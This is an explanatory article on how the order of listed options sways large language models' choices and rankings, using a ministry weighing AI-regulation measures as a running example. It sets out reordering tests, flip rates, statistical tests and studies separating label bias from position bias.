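# Option-order and position bias in AI rankings of policy alternatives

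## Why the order of a list can change an AI's policy advice

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on large quantities of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models, and people now use them to compare options as well as to write. When a model chooses from a list, its choice can depend on the order of the options, even when the order has no bearing on their merits. An *order effect* is any change of answer that comes from listing the same options in a different order. One source of order effects is *position bias*, a tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list. Survey respondents show order effects too.

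Suppose a ministry has to decide how to regulate advanced AI, and has four measures on the table:

- a licence before training, so that a developer needs the government's permission before it builds a large model
- mandatory incident reporting, so that developers must tell a regulator about serious failures
- strict liability, so that a developer pays for the harm its system causes, careless or not
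- voluntary standards, which firms may adopt or ignore

In an invented example, an official gives a model this list and asks which measure to adopt. The model picks the licence and gives three paragraphs of sensible reasons. A colleague reverses the list and asks again, and the model picks voluntary standards, with three equally sensible paragraphs. Nothing in the way a model works rules this out, but only measurement can show how often real models do it on policy questions.

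### How a list becomes an answer

The model answers by extending a text, not by looking up the best of the four measures in a table. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) describe the procedure in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, a guide for policymakers. The model splits the text into tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols, and converts each token into a string of numbers. It uses all the tokens together to compute a probability for every token that could come next. It then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because the draw usually involves chance, the same question can get two different answers even when the list is unchanged.

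A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance comes in. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token $i$, and the temperature $T$ governs how the scores turn into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As a made-up example, suppose the reply opens with the name of the chosen measure, and the only two options are the licence, with a score of 2.0, and voluntary standards, with a score of 1.5. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the licence 62% of the time. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and as the temperature falls towards zero it does so almost always.

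Reversing the list gives the model a different sequence of tokens, so the scores may change. If they become 1.6 and 1.8, the licence's share at a temperature of 1 falls from 62% to 45%. An official who asks once in each order could easily miss that change or attribute it to chance. At a temperature of zero, the answer switches from the licence every time to voluntary standards every time. A low temperature makes a model's answers repeatable, but it does not stop them from depending on the order of the list, and it can turn a modest shift in the scores into a complete reversal.

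Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their recommendation then depends on hundreds or thousands of tokens, each influenced by the ones before it, so a small difference near the start can change which policy they recommend.

### Four ways to put the question

The ministry could ask the model to choose between two measures at a time, such as a licence and strict liability, and ask about each pair in both orders. Four measures make six pairs, so this takes twelve questions. If the model picks whichever measure is listed first both times, its choice depends on the order and the pair has no winner.

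It could also show all four measures and ask the model to choose one. Like the choice between two, this is a *forced choice* because the model must pick a listed option. Four measures can be listed in 24 orders, and the reversed list is only one of them.

A full ranking can change in part. The licence might stay on top while incident reporting and strict liability trade places below it. That swap matters if the ministry plans to adopt two measures, because it changes which one joins the licence, but not if it plans to adopt only one.

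Finally, the ministry could describe the four ideas and ask what it should do. In an *open recommendation* the model may combine the measures (for example, incident reporting now and a licence only for the very largest models), amend them or reject them all. This is probably the most natural way to use a chatbot. It is also the hardest to check for order effects, because two answers can agree in substance even if every sentence is different, or recommend the same package but give most of the space to whichever measure was listed first.

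Open-ended recommendations can differ greatly from any preset list of options. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes work in which researchers had a model draft a strategy against violent crime, had simulated stakeholders criticise the draft and suggest changes, kept the changes that improved it overall, and repeated the process. The result was more detailed than the answer to a plain request, though the researchers thought such drafts were suitable only for starting a discussion.

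Sometimes a model only scores the policies, and a formula ranks them. In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score local climate policies on a set of criteria, mostly about quality of life, then used a standard formula to turn the scores into a ranking. The result roughly agreed with a ranking built from scores by members of the research team, who were mostly students. If a model sees all the policies together while scoring them, their order could still affect the ranking, but only through the scores.

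### What an exam can reveal and a policy question cannot

Much of the evidence on position bias comes from multiple-choice exams, because each question has a correct answer that the tester can move. The tester can put the correct option first in a thousand questions, record how many the model gets right, and then repeat the test with the correct option second, third, and last. The questions don't get any harder, so if the model scores, say, 90% when the correct option is first and 75% when it is last, the change in position caused the drop.

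*Maya a1* (2026) uses this method on *decision models*, which return a probability for each listed option and write no prose. The test set had 951 questions with three or more options. For questions with up to five options, the testers rotated the list until every option had appeared once in every position, then measured accuracy separately for each position of the correct option. On the 605 questions in English, an English-language model changed its answer under at least one reordering 19.7% of the time. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) reports the same weakness across ten models, which lose accuracy when the options change places. Answers change less often when the model is more confident, but they still change. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) compared answers before and after a shuffle and found that more than a third changed where the model's certainty was below 0.8,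 and 7% changed even where it was 0.999 or higher. These percentages don't carry over to the ministry, which is using a chatbot on a quite different kind of question, but they are a reason to suspect that the order of the options may affect the chatbot's answer too.

The ministry's list has no correct option to move. When the model picks the licence from the top of the list, either the licence's content or its position could explain the choice. Reversing the list, so that voluntary standards come first and the licence last, helps separate these explanations. If the model now picks voluntary standards, it has taken the first option both times, a pattern known as *primacy*. (Taking the last option both times would be *recency*.) If it picks the licence again, reversing the list made no difference, though another order might. If it switches from the licence to strict liability, a simple pull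 towards one end of the list does not explain the change, which may be due to chance. At any temperature above zero, the ministry has to ask several times in each order to distinguish an order effect from random variation.

The ministry's list has no letters or numbers. This keeps the example simple, because a label such as "A" can itself influence the AI's choice.

### Testing for consistency without an answer key

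Reversing the list is a simple case of a general method for finding mistakes in a model's decisions when nobody can verify the decisions themselves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes testing the model against rules that connect several questions. If the inputs stand in some relation $P$, then the correct answers, whatever they are, must stand in some relation $Q$. For example, a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the second figure is lower, at least one of the two is wrong, and one can see this without knowing anything about football.

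The simplest such rule is *invariance*, the requirement that equivalent inputs get equivalent answers. For the ministry, $P$ holds when two prompts contain the same four measures in the same words and differ only in their order. $Q$ holds when both answers name the same measure, regardless of its position in the list. A single violation shows that the AI is inconsistent. Passing shows less, because even testing all 24 orders of the four measures would settle the matter for only one wording of one question.

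The method works even on models that play far better than the person checking. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program stronger than any human, on 200,000 positions without pawns or castling, where rotating or mirroring the board does not affect the game. The program rates a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its ratings of the original and the transformed position differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.25 in 0.6%. Letting the program search further made these differences rarer but did not eliminate them, so a model's skill does not guarantee that it will rate equivalent positions the same way.

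In chess, a large enough violation proves an error, because a position has only one true value. A policy question may have no single right answer. Fluri and colleagues assume that a correct answer exists but is out of reach, whereas the RAND researchers deliberately set aside the idea of a single right answer. If the licence and voluntary standards are equally good for the ministry, a model that recommends one and later the other has made no error. The violation still shows that the order settled the choice, and that the three paragraphs of reasons under the recommendation do not explain why the model made it.

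A stable answer can still be a bad one. A model that always picks the measure with the longest description will choose the same measure in all 24 orders, and so will a model that always picks voluntary standards because its training text was full of praise for them. Reordering the list cannot reveal either fault, because neither depends on order.

Other lists change meaning when they are reversed. Suppose the four measures are the steps of a staged plan: voluntary standards this year, incident reporting next year, then liability, and a licence once the regulator has the staff to run one. Reversing the list produces a different plan, in which the licence comes into force before the regulator has the staff to issue it. A model that approves the first plan and rejects the second is responding correctly. Order also matters when a heading says the list runs from cheapest to most expensive, or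 when the third item begins "as above, but". $P$ fails in all these cases, and a change of answer is not a fault.

The case is less clear when the author of a list meant nothing by its order, but a reader might reasonably guess that the first item is the main proposal. A ministry that wants to test for position bias without this ambiguity should say in the question that the order is arbitrary.

### How governments use models in policy work

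Officials already ask models for something like this. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, says language models are increasingly used to synthesise evidence and suggest a policy intervention to achieve a goal. Its example is a 2024 demonstration in which Redbox, a UK government tool, analysed a document on problems with the National Grid and summarised ideas for improving it from a report by the energy regulator. *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) draws on 31 interviews across eight European administrations, in which civil servants said they use the tools to draft briefs, generate alternatives and test ideas. Many European Commission departments are piloting such tools for policy analysis.

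Sources differ on how common AI is in policy work. In New Zealand, the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* counted 545 uses in 2026, up from 272 in the previous round. Policy was among the common areas of use, and generative AI was the most common type. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers 200 uses across many countries, found less activity in policymaking than in public services, and fewer language models than older methods. In Britain, a trade union surveyed more than 2,000 civil service managers in 2025. Bowie (2026) reports in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?* that nearly two in three had used AI, but nine in ten of those had used it only for basic administrative tasks.

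These counts sort uses by area of government or kind of task. They do not show how often officials ask a model to choose from a list, and the departments themselves may not know. The UK Ministry of Defence, for example, does not centrally track AI use in policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the tools produce, according to Thomas (2026).

Official encouragement to use AI is growing nonetheless. *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged officials to limit their use of AI. Advice on using AI well is mostly about checking its output. Fourie and colleagues tell policymakers to treat a model's output as unverified, compare it with original sources and expert judgement, and name a person responsible for each decision it contributed to. Britain's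 *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* of January 2024, since superseded, warned that a tool can give different responses when asked the same question twice.

This advice is sound, but most of it would not catch an order effect. Checking sources exposes an invented statistic, but it does not help when the cases for the licence and for voluntary standards are both accurate and only the order of the list decided which one the official read. Asking twice does not help if the list stays the same both times. Expert judgement might help if the expert already has a view of the four measures, but a ministry with a settled view would have had less reason to ask the AI.

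## Testing for order effects by permuting the options

Reversing a list once can show that an answer can change, but not how often it changes or whether the order caused the change. To find out, a tester asks the model many questions, each with its options in several orders, and compares the answers by content. Many papers call this *reordering test* a permutation test, but statisticians already use that name for something else.

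### Running the test

The tester changes only the order of the options and keeps their descriptions, the instructions, the model version and the temperature the same. If the tester describes the same option as "a licence before training" in one prompt and "mandatory licensing" in the next, a change of answer could come from the order or from the wording. Each prompt goes into a new conversation so that the model's earlier answers are not in its context.

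With two options, the tester can use both possible orders. Four options have 24 orders, so testers often use a smaller set in which every option appears in every position equally often, but this will miss some unstable answers. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put 1,700 exam questions to Jev 1.13, a commercial decision model, in eight orders each. On 231 questions, the model was right in the original order and wrong in at least one of the others. Reversing the list exposed only 105 of these, and the eighth order still exposed 11 that the earlier orders had missed.

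The original order is somewhat suspect because whoever compiled the list may have left information in it. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, gave models the age, sex and political position of real adults and asked which of two policy proposals each person would choose. In the French and Brazilian data, the proposal the person had chosen always came first. When the researchers explained the political scale more clearly to one model, its agreement with the French participants rose by 12.1 percentage points in that order but fell by 6.0 points when the proposals were swapped. Testing only the original order would have shown a large improvement, but the average gain over both orders was about 3 points.

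After collecting the answers, the tester converts each letter or position back to the option it stood for. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) gives an example of the error this prevents. In one question with two answers, A stood for "poor people", and a decision model called Laya gave A a probability of 0.83. With the answers swapped, A stood for "rich people", and Laya gave A a probability of 0.84. Comparing the results by letter would make Laya look almost perfectly consistent, even though it had switched from favoring "poor people" to favoring "rich people".

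Finally, the tester checks whether the same option won in every order and which positions in the list the winning options held.

### Why each order needs repeats

The licence discussed earlier won 62% of the time in the original order and 45% in the reversed one, so the order does matter. But an official who asks once in each order and sees the recommendation change has learned almost nothing about whether it matters, because the answers often differ even when the order stays the same. Two answers will disagree 2 × 0.62 × 0.38 = 47% of the time if both use the original order, 50% if both use the reversed order, and 51% if each uses a different order.

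The general rule for two options is simple. If an option wins with probability $a$ in one order and $b$ in the other, disagreement between the orders exceeds the average disagreement within them by exactly

$$(a+b-2ab)-\left(a+b-a^2-b^2\right)=(a-b)^2.$$

A shift of 17 percentage points adds only 3 points to the baseline rate of disagreement, which can only be measured by repeating the same order.

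Song and colleagues measured this baseline by sending each question eight times in its original order, then comparing the results with those from the eight different orders. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a chat model, changed its choice at least once on 51.1% of questions when the order varied and on 46.3% when it stayed the same, a difference of only 4.8 points. Across six chat models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, reordering added between 2.1 and 7.2 points, compared with about 26 points for the two versions of Jev.

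Comparing disagreement between different orders with disagreement between repeats of the same order is fair only if both use the same number of answers, since more answers give more chances to disagree. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026), GPT-6-luna changed its answer at least once across four orders on 34% of exam questions. When answers were compared two at a time, the disagreement rate was 21% between different orders and 17% between repeats of the same order. For two other OpenAI models, the two rates were nearly identical. These small gaps do not show that order has little effect, because under the squared rule fairly large shifts in probability produce a gap of only a few points.

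Sometimes a model's choices vary so little when the same comparison is repeated that the variation barely matters. When *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated 493 comparisons from political science studies, Jev picked the same winner 98.6% of the time. Its winner changed in 8.8% and 8.5% of pairs when the statements in two studies were swapped, so most of those changes must come from the order. Other results vary much more between runs. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), GPT-3.5 chose between film summaries in two runs of the same test on the same day. It picked the first summary 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other, so a single run could have supported either a strong preference for the second position or almost no preference.

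Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, turned the baseline into a score. They studied models that judge which of two texts is better, and defined *repetition stability* as the share of repeats that give the most common answer, averaged over all prompts:

$$RS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\max_k c_{jk}}{n_j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $n_j$ is the number of repeats of prompt $j$, and $c_{jk}$ is the number of those repeats that gave answer $k$. A score of 1 means the answers never varied. With the three repeats that Shi and colleagues used, a model that chose between two options with equal probability would still average 0.75.

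Random variation can also be larger than a high repeatability score suggests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 on one set of tasks, so two repeats of the same prompt disagreed up to 8% of the time. Its choice of winner changed in 18% of pairs when the texts swapped places. The gap between 8% and 18% supports Shi and colleagues' conclusion that position bias in capable models is not random variation, but chance could still account for a good part of the 18%.

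### Measuring flips in 200 pairs of policies

Suppose a tester has 200 pairs of policies and asks a model to choose from each pair in both orders. The temperature is zero and the model gives one fixed answer per order, so there are 400 answers. The numbers are invented:

| What the model does | Pairs | Answers | Answers that pick the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same winner | 120 | 240 | 120 |
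| Picks the first-listed option both times | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Picks the second-listed option both times | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 400 | 240 |

When the same option wins in both orders, the pair adds exactly one answer to the last column, because that option is listed first in one order and second in the other.

The *first-shown share* is the share of answers that pick whichever option appeared first. Here it is 240 out of 400, or 60%. The *flip rate* is the share of pairs whose winner changes when their order is reversed. Here it is 80 out of 200, or 40%.

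The first-shown share measures position bias only if each option comes first equally often. A tester who showed each pair in only one order, with the better policy first most of the time, could get a share of 80% from a model whose choices depended only on merit. *JEV versus LLMs* does not compare its position effects with those in the original studies because those studies used a single order.

Shi and colleagues use two related measures. *Position consistency* is the share of questions on which the same option wins in every order. For pairs it is simply one minus the flip rate, so here it is 60%. *Preference fairness* runs from −1, when the model picks the first place every time, to +1, when it picks the last. Their formula multiplies counts by rates. If $q$ pairs go to the first place both times and $r$ pairs go to the second, the raw score is

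$$r\cdot\frac{r}{r+q}-q\cdot\frac{q}{r+q}=r-q.$$

Dividing the difference by the number of pairs gives a score between −1 and +1. In the example, the score is (20 − 60)/200 = −0.2, a moderate preference for the first place. For longer lists, the score counts the first place as primacy and every other place as recency, so a model that always picked the middle of three options would appear to favour the end of the list.

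### Why a first-shown share near 50% does not show stability

Let $f$ be the fraction of pairs that go to the first place both times, $s$ the fraction that go to the second both times, and $c$ the fraction that keep their winner. These add up to 1. The first-shown share is $p=f+c/2$, so

$$2p-1=2f+c-(f+s+c)=f-s.$$

The flip rate is $f+s$. A sum of two fractions can't be smaller than the difference between them, which gives a lower bound:

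$$\text{flip rate}=f+s\;\geq\;|f-s|=|2p-1|.$$

With a first-shown share of 60%, the flip rate must be at least 20%. The true rate in the example is 40%, twice that minimum. The 20 pairs that went to the second place cancelled 20 of the 60 that went to the first, so the first-shown share reflects only the remaining 40. The share sets no upper limit on the flip rate. A share of 60% is compatible with any flip rate from 20% to 100%, and a share of 50% with any flip rate. Preference fairness has the same weakness, because for pairs it equals $1-2p$ and so carries the same information as the first-shown share.

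Both extremes occur in practice. pairwiseLLM is a software package that has models compare pieces of student writing. Its *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing* reports results for 190 pairs, each shown in both orders, under five different prompts. With one prompt, DeepSeek-R1 had a first-shown share of 49.7% and a flip rate of 15%, and a standard test found no sign of bias. Those two figures work out to 14 pairs in which the model chose the first-shown piece both times and 15 in which it chose the second-shown piece both times. With another prompt, GPT-4o had a first-shown share of 41.8% and a flip rate of 16.3%, the lowest possible for that share. In all 31 of its flips, it chose the second-shown piece both times.

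The bound is also useful for reading results on policies. In the French and Brazilian tests by Fuentes-Jofre and Candia, the share of answers that picked the first-listed proposal ranged from 36% to 64%, and swapping the proposals changed between 12.3% and 30.2% of choices. A share of 36% or 64% requires a flip rate of about 28%. The models at those extremes were therefore close to the bound, and nearly all their flips went the same way. (The first-listed proposal always carried the letter A, so the pull could come from the letter.)

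Ok and colleagues prove a more general version for longer lists. They ask each question in a set of orders that puts every option in every place equally often, and use the standard deviation to measure how unevenly the chosen places are spread. This unevenness equals the flip rate, the share of questions whose winner changes with the order, multiplied by the unevenness among those questions. In the 200 pairs, 80 (40%) flipped, and 75% of the answers in those flips went to the first place, which is 25 points from an even split. Multiplying 25 points by 40% gives 10 points, the distance of the overall first-shown share from an even split. The same reasoning gives a bound for four options. If the first place wins a share $p$ of the answers, and $p$ is above a quarter, then at least $(4p-1)/3$ of the questions must change their winner across the orders. For example, a first-shown share of 40%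 implies that at least 20% of the questions do so.

If the model's answers vary randomly, the arithmetic still holds for the recorded answers as long as there is one per order. But some of the flips would then have happened without any reordering, and estimating how many requires running the same order more than once.

### Comparing full rankings

When the model ranks all the options, flips are too crude a measure, since two rankings can agree on almost everything. *Kendall's tau* compares them pair by pair. If $C$ is the number of pairs of options that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders, then for $n$ options without ties

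$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The ministry's four measures make six pairs. If the original list and the reversed list produce identical rankings, tau is 1. If incident reporting and strict liability swap places and nothing else changes, five pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A model that repeats the list it receives gets −1, because its second ranking is the reverse of its first.

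Tau gives every pair equal weight, so it is also 0.67 if the licence and incident reporting trade places at the top, although that swap changes which measure the ministry adopts and the other swap may not. A tester should therefore report how often the top choice changes alongside tau. Rankings also need a baseline of repeats, because an average tau of 0.8 between orders is evidence of an order effect only if repeats of the same order agree more closely than that.

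### Testing whether the pull could be chance

In the 200 pairs, 60 flips went to the first place and 20 to the second. To find out whether such a lopsided result could be luck, the tester can ignore the 120 pairs that kept their winner, because they carry no information about direction. If neither place had an advantage, each of the 80 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The expected number going to the first place is 40, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{80}/2=4.47$. The actual number is 20 higher, so

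$$z=\frac{60-40}{4.47}=\frac{60-20}{\sqrt{60+20}}\approx 4.5.$$

The *exact test*, which is the exact form of McNemar's test, adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of using the standard deviation. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 has a probability of about 0.000009. The exact test is the better choice for small numbers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against methods that assume a bell curve when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and here there are only 80 flips.

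A *chi-square test* on positions handles lists of any length. It compares how often the chosen option stood in each place with how often it would stand there if place made no difference:

$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Here $O_i$ is the number of answers that picked place $i$ and $E_i$ is the number expected. The 400 answers split 240 to 160 against an expected 200 each, so the statistic is 8 + 8 = 16. For two places this is the same as a $z$ of 4.0, which is slightly weaker evidence than the exact test gives on the same data, because the chi-square test treats all 400 answers as coin tosses even though 240 of them come from stable pairs that always split evenly.

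This loss can hide a real bias. With one of the prompts in pairwiseLLM's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same winner in both orders for 171 of 190 pairs. A test on all 380 answers gave a p-value of 0.137, which most people would read as no evidence of bias. But the published figures imply that, in the 19 pairs where the winner changed, the model chose the second item both times in 17 and the first item both times in only 2. An exact test on those 19 pairs gives a p-value of 0.0007.

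Testers who borrow these methods from exams can miss position bias if they count only right and wrong answers. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) applies McNemar's test to right and wrong answers on a law school admission test, before and after the options are shuffled. Small models changed 25–30% of their answers but lost about as many correct answers as they gained, and the paper attributes the changes to randomness. That conclusion doesn't follow, because even a model that always picks the first option will gain about as many correct answers as it loses if the correct options are spread over all positions in both orders. Repeated runs in the original order would have settled the question by showing how often answers change without a shuffle. A test on policies has to count how often the model picks each position from the start.

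Neither test can detect order effects that cancel out. If the 80 flips had split 40 to 40, both tests would have found nothing, even though the flip rate would still have been 40%. A *randomisation test* can find such effects if the tester has asked each question several times in each order. Suppose the ministry asks ten times in each order, and the licence wins 9 times in the original order and 3 times in the reversed one, a gap of six wins. The tester shuffles the labels that record which order each of the 20 answers came from, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. A gap of six or more wins, in either direction, occurs in only about 2% of shuffles. If the order made no difference, the labels would be arbitrary, so a gap this large would be rare. With many questions, the tester can average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their signs, so that opposite effects don't cancel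 out.

Statisticians also use "permutation test" to mean a randomisation test, which differs from a reordering test. A reordering test changes the prompt and needs new answers from the model, while a randomisation test shuffles answers the tester already has and can test things unrelated to order. For instance, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) shuffled the names of the models to test whether the models differed from one another.

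### How ties hide flips

Many tests let the model declare a tie, which seems fair because two policies may be equally good. This option can lower the flip rate without making the model any less sensitive to order. Suppose 80 of the 200 pairs flip, and the tester then adds a "no clear preference" option. If the model chooses it in both orders for 50 of those 80 pairs, the flip rate drops from 40% to 15%. All 50 flips may come back if the ministry then requires a choice.

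*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* tested decision models on questions about social stereotypes. Jev changed its choice on only 1% of questions when the options were reordered, but it almost always abstained. Laya, which almost never abstained, changed its choice on 22–33%. These rates do not show that Jev is less sensitive to order, because it made so few choices that could change.

Failed answers cause the same problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a position consistency of 0.92 on one set of tasks in *Judging the Judges*, but 96% of its answers there were unusable, and Shi and colleagues treat the score as invalid. A tester should report the share of ties and failures next to the flip rate, along with the flip rate among decided pairs, which in the example is 30 out of 150, or 20%. The tester should also decide in advance how to count a pair that has a winner in one order and a tie in the other,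 because counting it as stable hides more of the order effect.

### Why variants of one scenario are not independent

Writing 200 different policy questions takes a long time, so a tester might instead write 20 scenarios and make ten variants of each by changing the country or the budget. Ten variants provide less evidence than ten separate questions because their results are likely to be similar. If a model ranks the first-listed option highest in one version of a question about licensing, it will probably do the same in several others.

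*GYROval* (2026) applies a standard correction from survey research, the *design effect*. If each scenario has $n$ variants and the results within a scenario have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of

$$1+\rho(n-1).$$

With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The 200 pairs carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the $z$ of 4.5 falls to 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The flip rate is still 40%, but the tester can no longer be confident that the model favours the first place in general, rather than only in a few scenarios that were each repeated ten times.

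Asking about each of the 200 pairs ten times in each order raises the same issue, because it produces 4,000 answers but still only 200 pairs. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, notes that treating repeats as independent makes the error look smaller than it is. Its remedy is to resample whole groups of related answers. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia did this with human participants, keeping each person's 20 decisions together.

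*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for how much the answers within a group agree. If the answers in a group always match, the group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, each answer counts in full. According to *GYROval*, the method usually needs at least about 50 groups. If the groups are scenarios and there are only 20, a randomisation test may be safer. For each scenario, the tester subtracts the number of flips to the second place from the number to the first, then adds up these differences. The tester then recalculates the total thousands of times, each time reversing the sign of the difference for a random selection of scenarios. If few of these totals are as far from zero as the original, the pull towards one place holds across scenarios.

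## Separating the pull of a label from the pull of a place

If the ministry letters its four measures A to D, the licence is both option A and the first option. A model that keeps picking it may favour the licence itself, the letter A or the top of the list. Reversing the order of the measures but leaving the letters in place can't show whether the model favours the letter or the position, because A is still at the top.

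*PageRecall* (2026) reports this problem in a system that answers questions from scientific literature. On 50 multiple-choice questions, it chose D 22 times, C 12 times, and A and B 8 times each, although the right answers were probably spread fairly evenly. D was always the last option, so either the letter or the position could explain the excess. Moving the answer texts between the letters and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 84% to 92%, but didn't show which was the cause.

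### Four versions of one list

To find the cause, a tester has to break the link between letter and place. The ministry could do this with four versions of its list:

| Version | The list from top to bottom | Choice of a model that always picks "A" | Choice of a model that always picks the first option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A licence, B reporting, C liability, D voluntary standards | Licence | Licence |
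| Measures move, letters stay | A voluntary standards, B liability, C reporting, D licence | Voluntary standards | Voluntary standards |
| Letters move, measures stay | D licence, C reporting, B liability, A voluntary standards | Voluntary standards | Licence |
| Measures move with their letters | D voluntary standards, C liability, B reporting, A licence | Licence | Voluntary standards |

If a test reassigns the letters but leaves the measures in place, a change of answer points to label bias. If it moves each measure together with its letter, a change points to position bias. The most common reordering test moves the measures while the letters stay fixed, so a change could come from either bias.

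The ministry could also remove the letters and have the model write out the name of its choice. Any order effect that remains cannot come from a letter. But this also changes the task, since the model now has to produce a phrase instead of a single character. Lists that run from D to A look odd, which may itself affect the answer.

### The exam experiments of 2023

Early work on exams measured the effect of option order before anyone had separated its causes. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, InstructGPT, on five sets of questions. They used the correct answers to search for the orders that helped and hurt each model most. The gap between the best and worst accuracy ranged from about 13 to 75 percentage points. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4 scored 92.3% in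 the original order, 84.2% in the worst orders and 97.3% in the best. An ordinary shuffle would not reach these extremes. Because the letters stayed in place while the answers moved, the gaps combine label bias and position bias, although the paper attributes them to position.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried to separate the pull of the label from the pull of the place in 20 models. The bias was large in some of them: Llama-30B scored 68.2% on a broad exam when every right answer was at A and 41.2% when every right answer was at D. To measure the imbalance, they grouped the questions by the letter of the right answer, computed the share that the model got right in each group, and took the standard deviation of these shares. It is near zero if the model treats all letters alike.

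GPT-3.5's imbalance between answer options was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters, so that B could mark any place in the list, left the imbalance at 5.1. If the places had caused it, the shuffle would have spread it evenly over the letters. Removing the letters cut it to 1.0. Zheng and colleagues concluded that label bias was a main cause. They built a correction, PriDe, that estimates a model's preference for each letter and removes it.

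Other models fitted this account less well. Without letters, the imbalance was still pronounced in Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, and it rose slightly in two Llama 2 models on two of the three exams. Removing the letters also changed how the researchers scored these open models. They compared the length-adjusted probabilities of whole answers instead of the probabilities of single letters, so some of the change in imbalance may come from the scoring.

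### Later experiments that moved labels and places separately

In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) used all three reversals in the table and counted how many answers changed. On the same exam, GPT-3.5 changed 24% of its answers when only the letters moved and 31% when the options moved with their letters. Across three commercial models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro) and six sets of questions, place mattered more than letter in 17 of 18 comparisons.

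This seems to contradict the 2023 result, but the two papers measured different things. Zheng and colleagues measured a lean towards particular letters over a whole exam, whereas a flip rate also counts changes that cancel out in such a lean. GPT-3.5 could therefore have had little overall preference for any place and still changed many answers when the places changed. (The papers also used different versions of it.)

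Brucks and Toubia (2025) separated the effects of label and position more fully in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first, or farther from it. They drew the sets at random and paired every order with every labelling, so an unbiased model would pick each position and each label half the time. In the first study, they sent 5,760 prompts to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and got 5,447 usable answers. GPT-4 picked the first option 63% of the time, and when the sets were labelled with letters, it picked "B" over "C" 74% of the time.

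Half of the prompts used symbols instead of letters, and there the balance between label and place was quite different. The published averages imply roughly these rates:

| Label | Chosen when listed first | Chosen when listed second |
|---|---|---|
| "B" (against "C") | 78% | 71% |
| "%" (against "*") | 78% | 31% |

GPT-4 usually chose B regardless of its position when the options were labeled with letters, but usually chose the first option when they were labeled with symbols. Replacing familiar labels with unfamiliar ones reduced label bias but made position bias much stronger. The two biases could also add up. When the prompt asked which set was closer and B came first, GPT-4 chose B 92% of the time.

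Columbia Business School's press release, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), presents the result as a bias for "Option A", although A always marked the reference set and was never a possible answer. When the options were labelled with letters, GPT-4 chose the first one only 54% of the time. Other models behaved differently. Llama 3.1 favoured "%" as strongly as "B", about 77% of the time in each case, so symbols are not neutral either.

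Removing option labels can also strengthen position bias. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters.

None of these tasks is much like choosing a policy. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, came closer by using dilemmas with no agreed answer, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model decides who should survive. The two scenarios were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Swapping the labels changed 10% of the choices of Mistral-7B, a small open model, while swapping the scenarios and leaving the labels in place changed 78%. A pull towards one place fits these figures better than the paper's interpretation, a preference for a label, because a model that followed labels would have changed its choice often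 in both tests.

Llama 3.1 70B showed the opposite pattern, changing 37% of its choices when the labels moved and 19% when the scenarios moved. This can happen when label and place pull in opposite directions, because moving the scenarios reverses both pulls and they partly cancel. The temperature was 0.6, so chance must account for some of the changes in both models.

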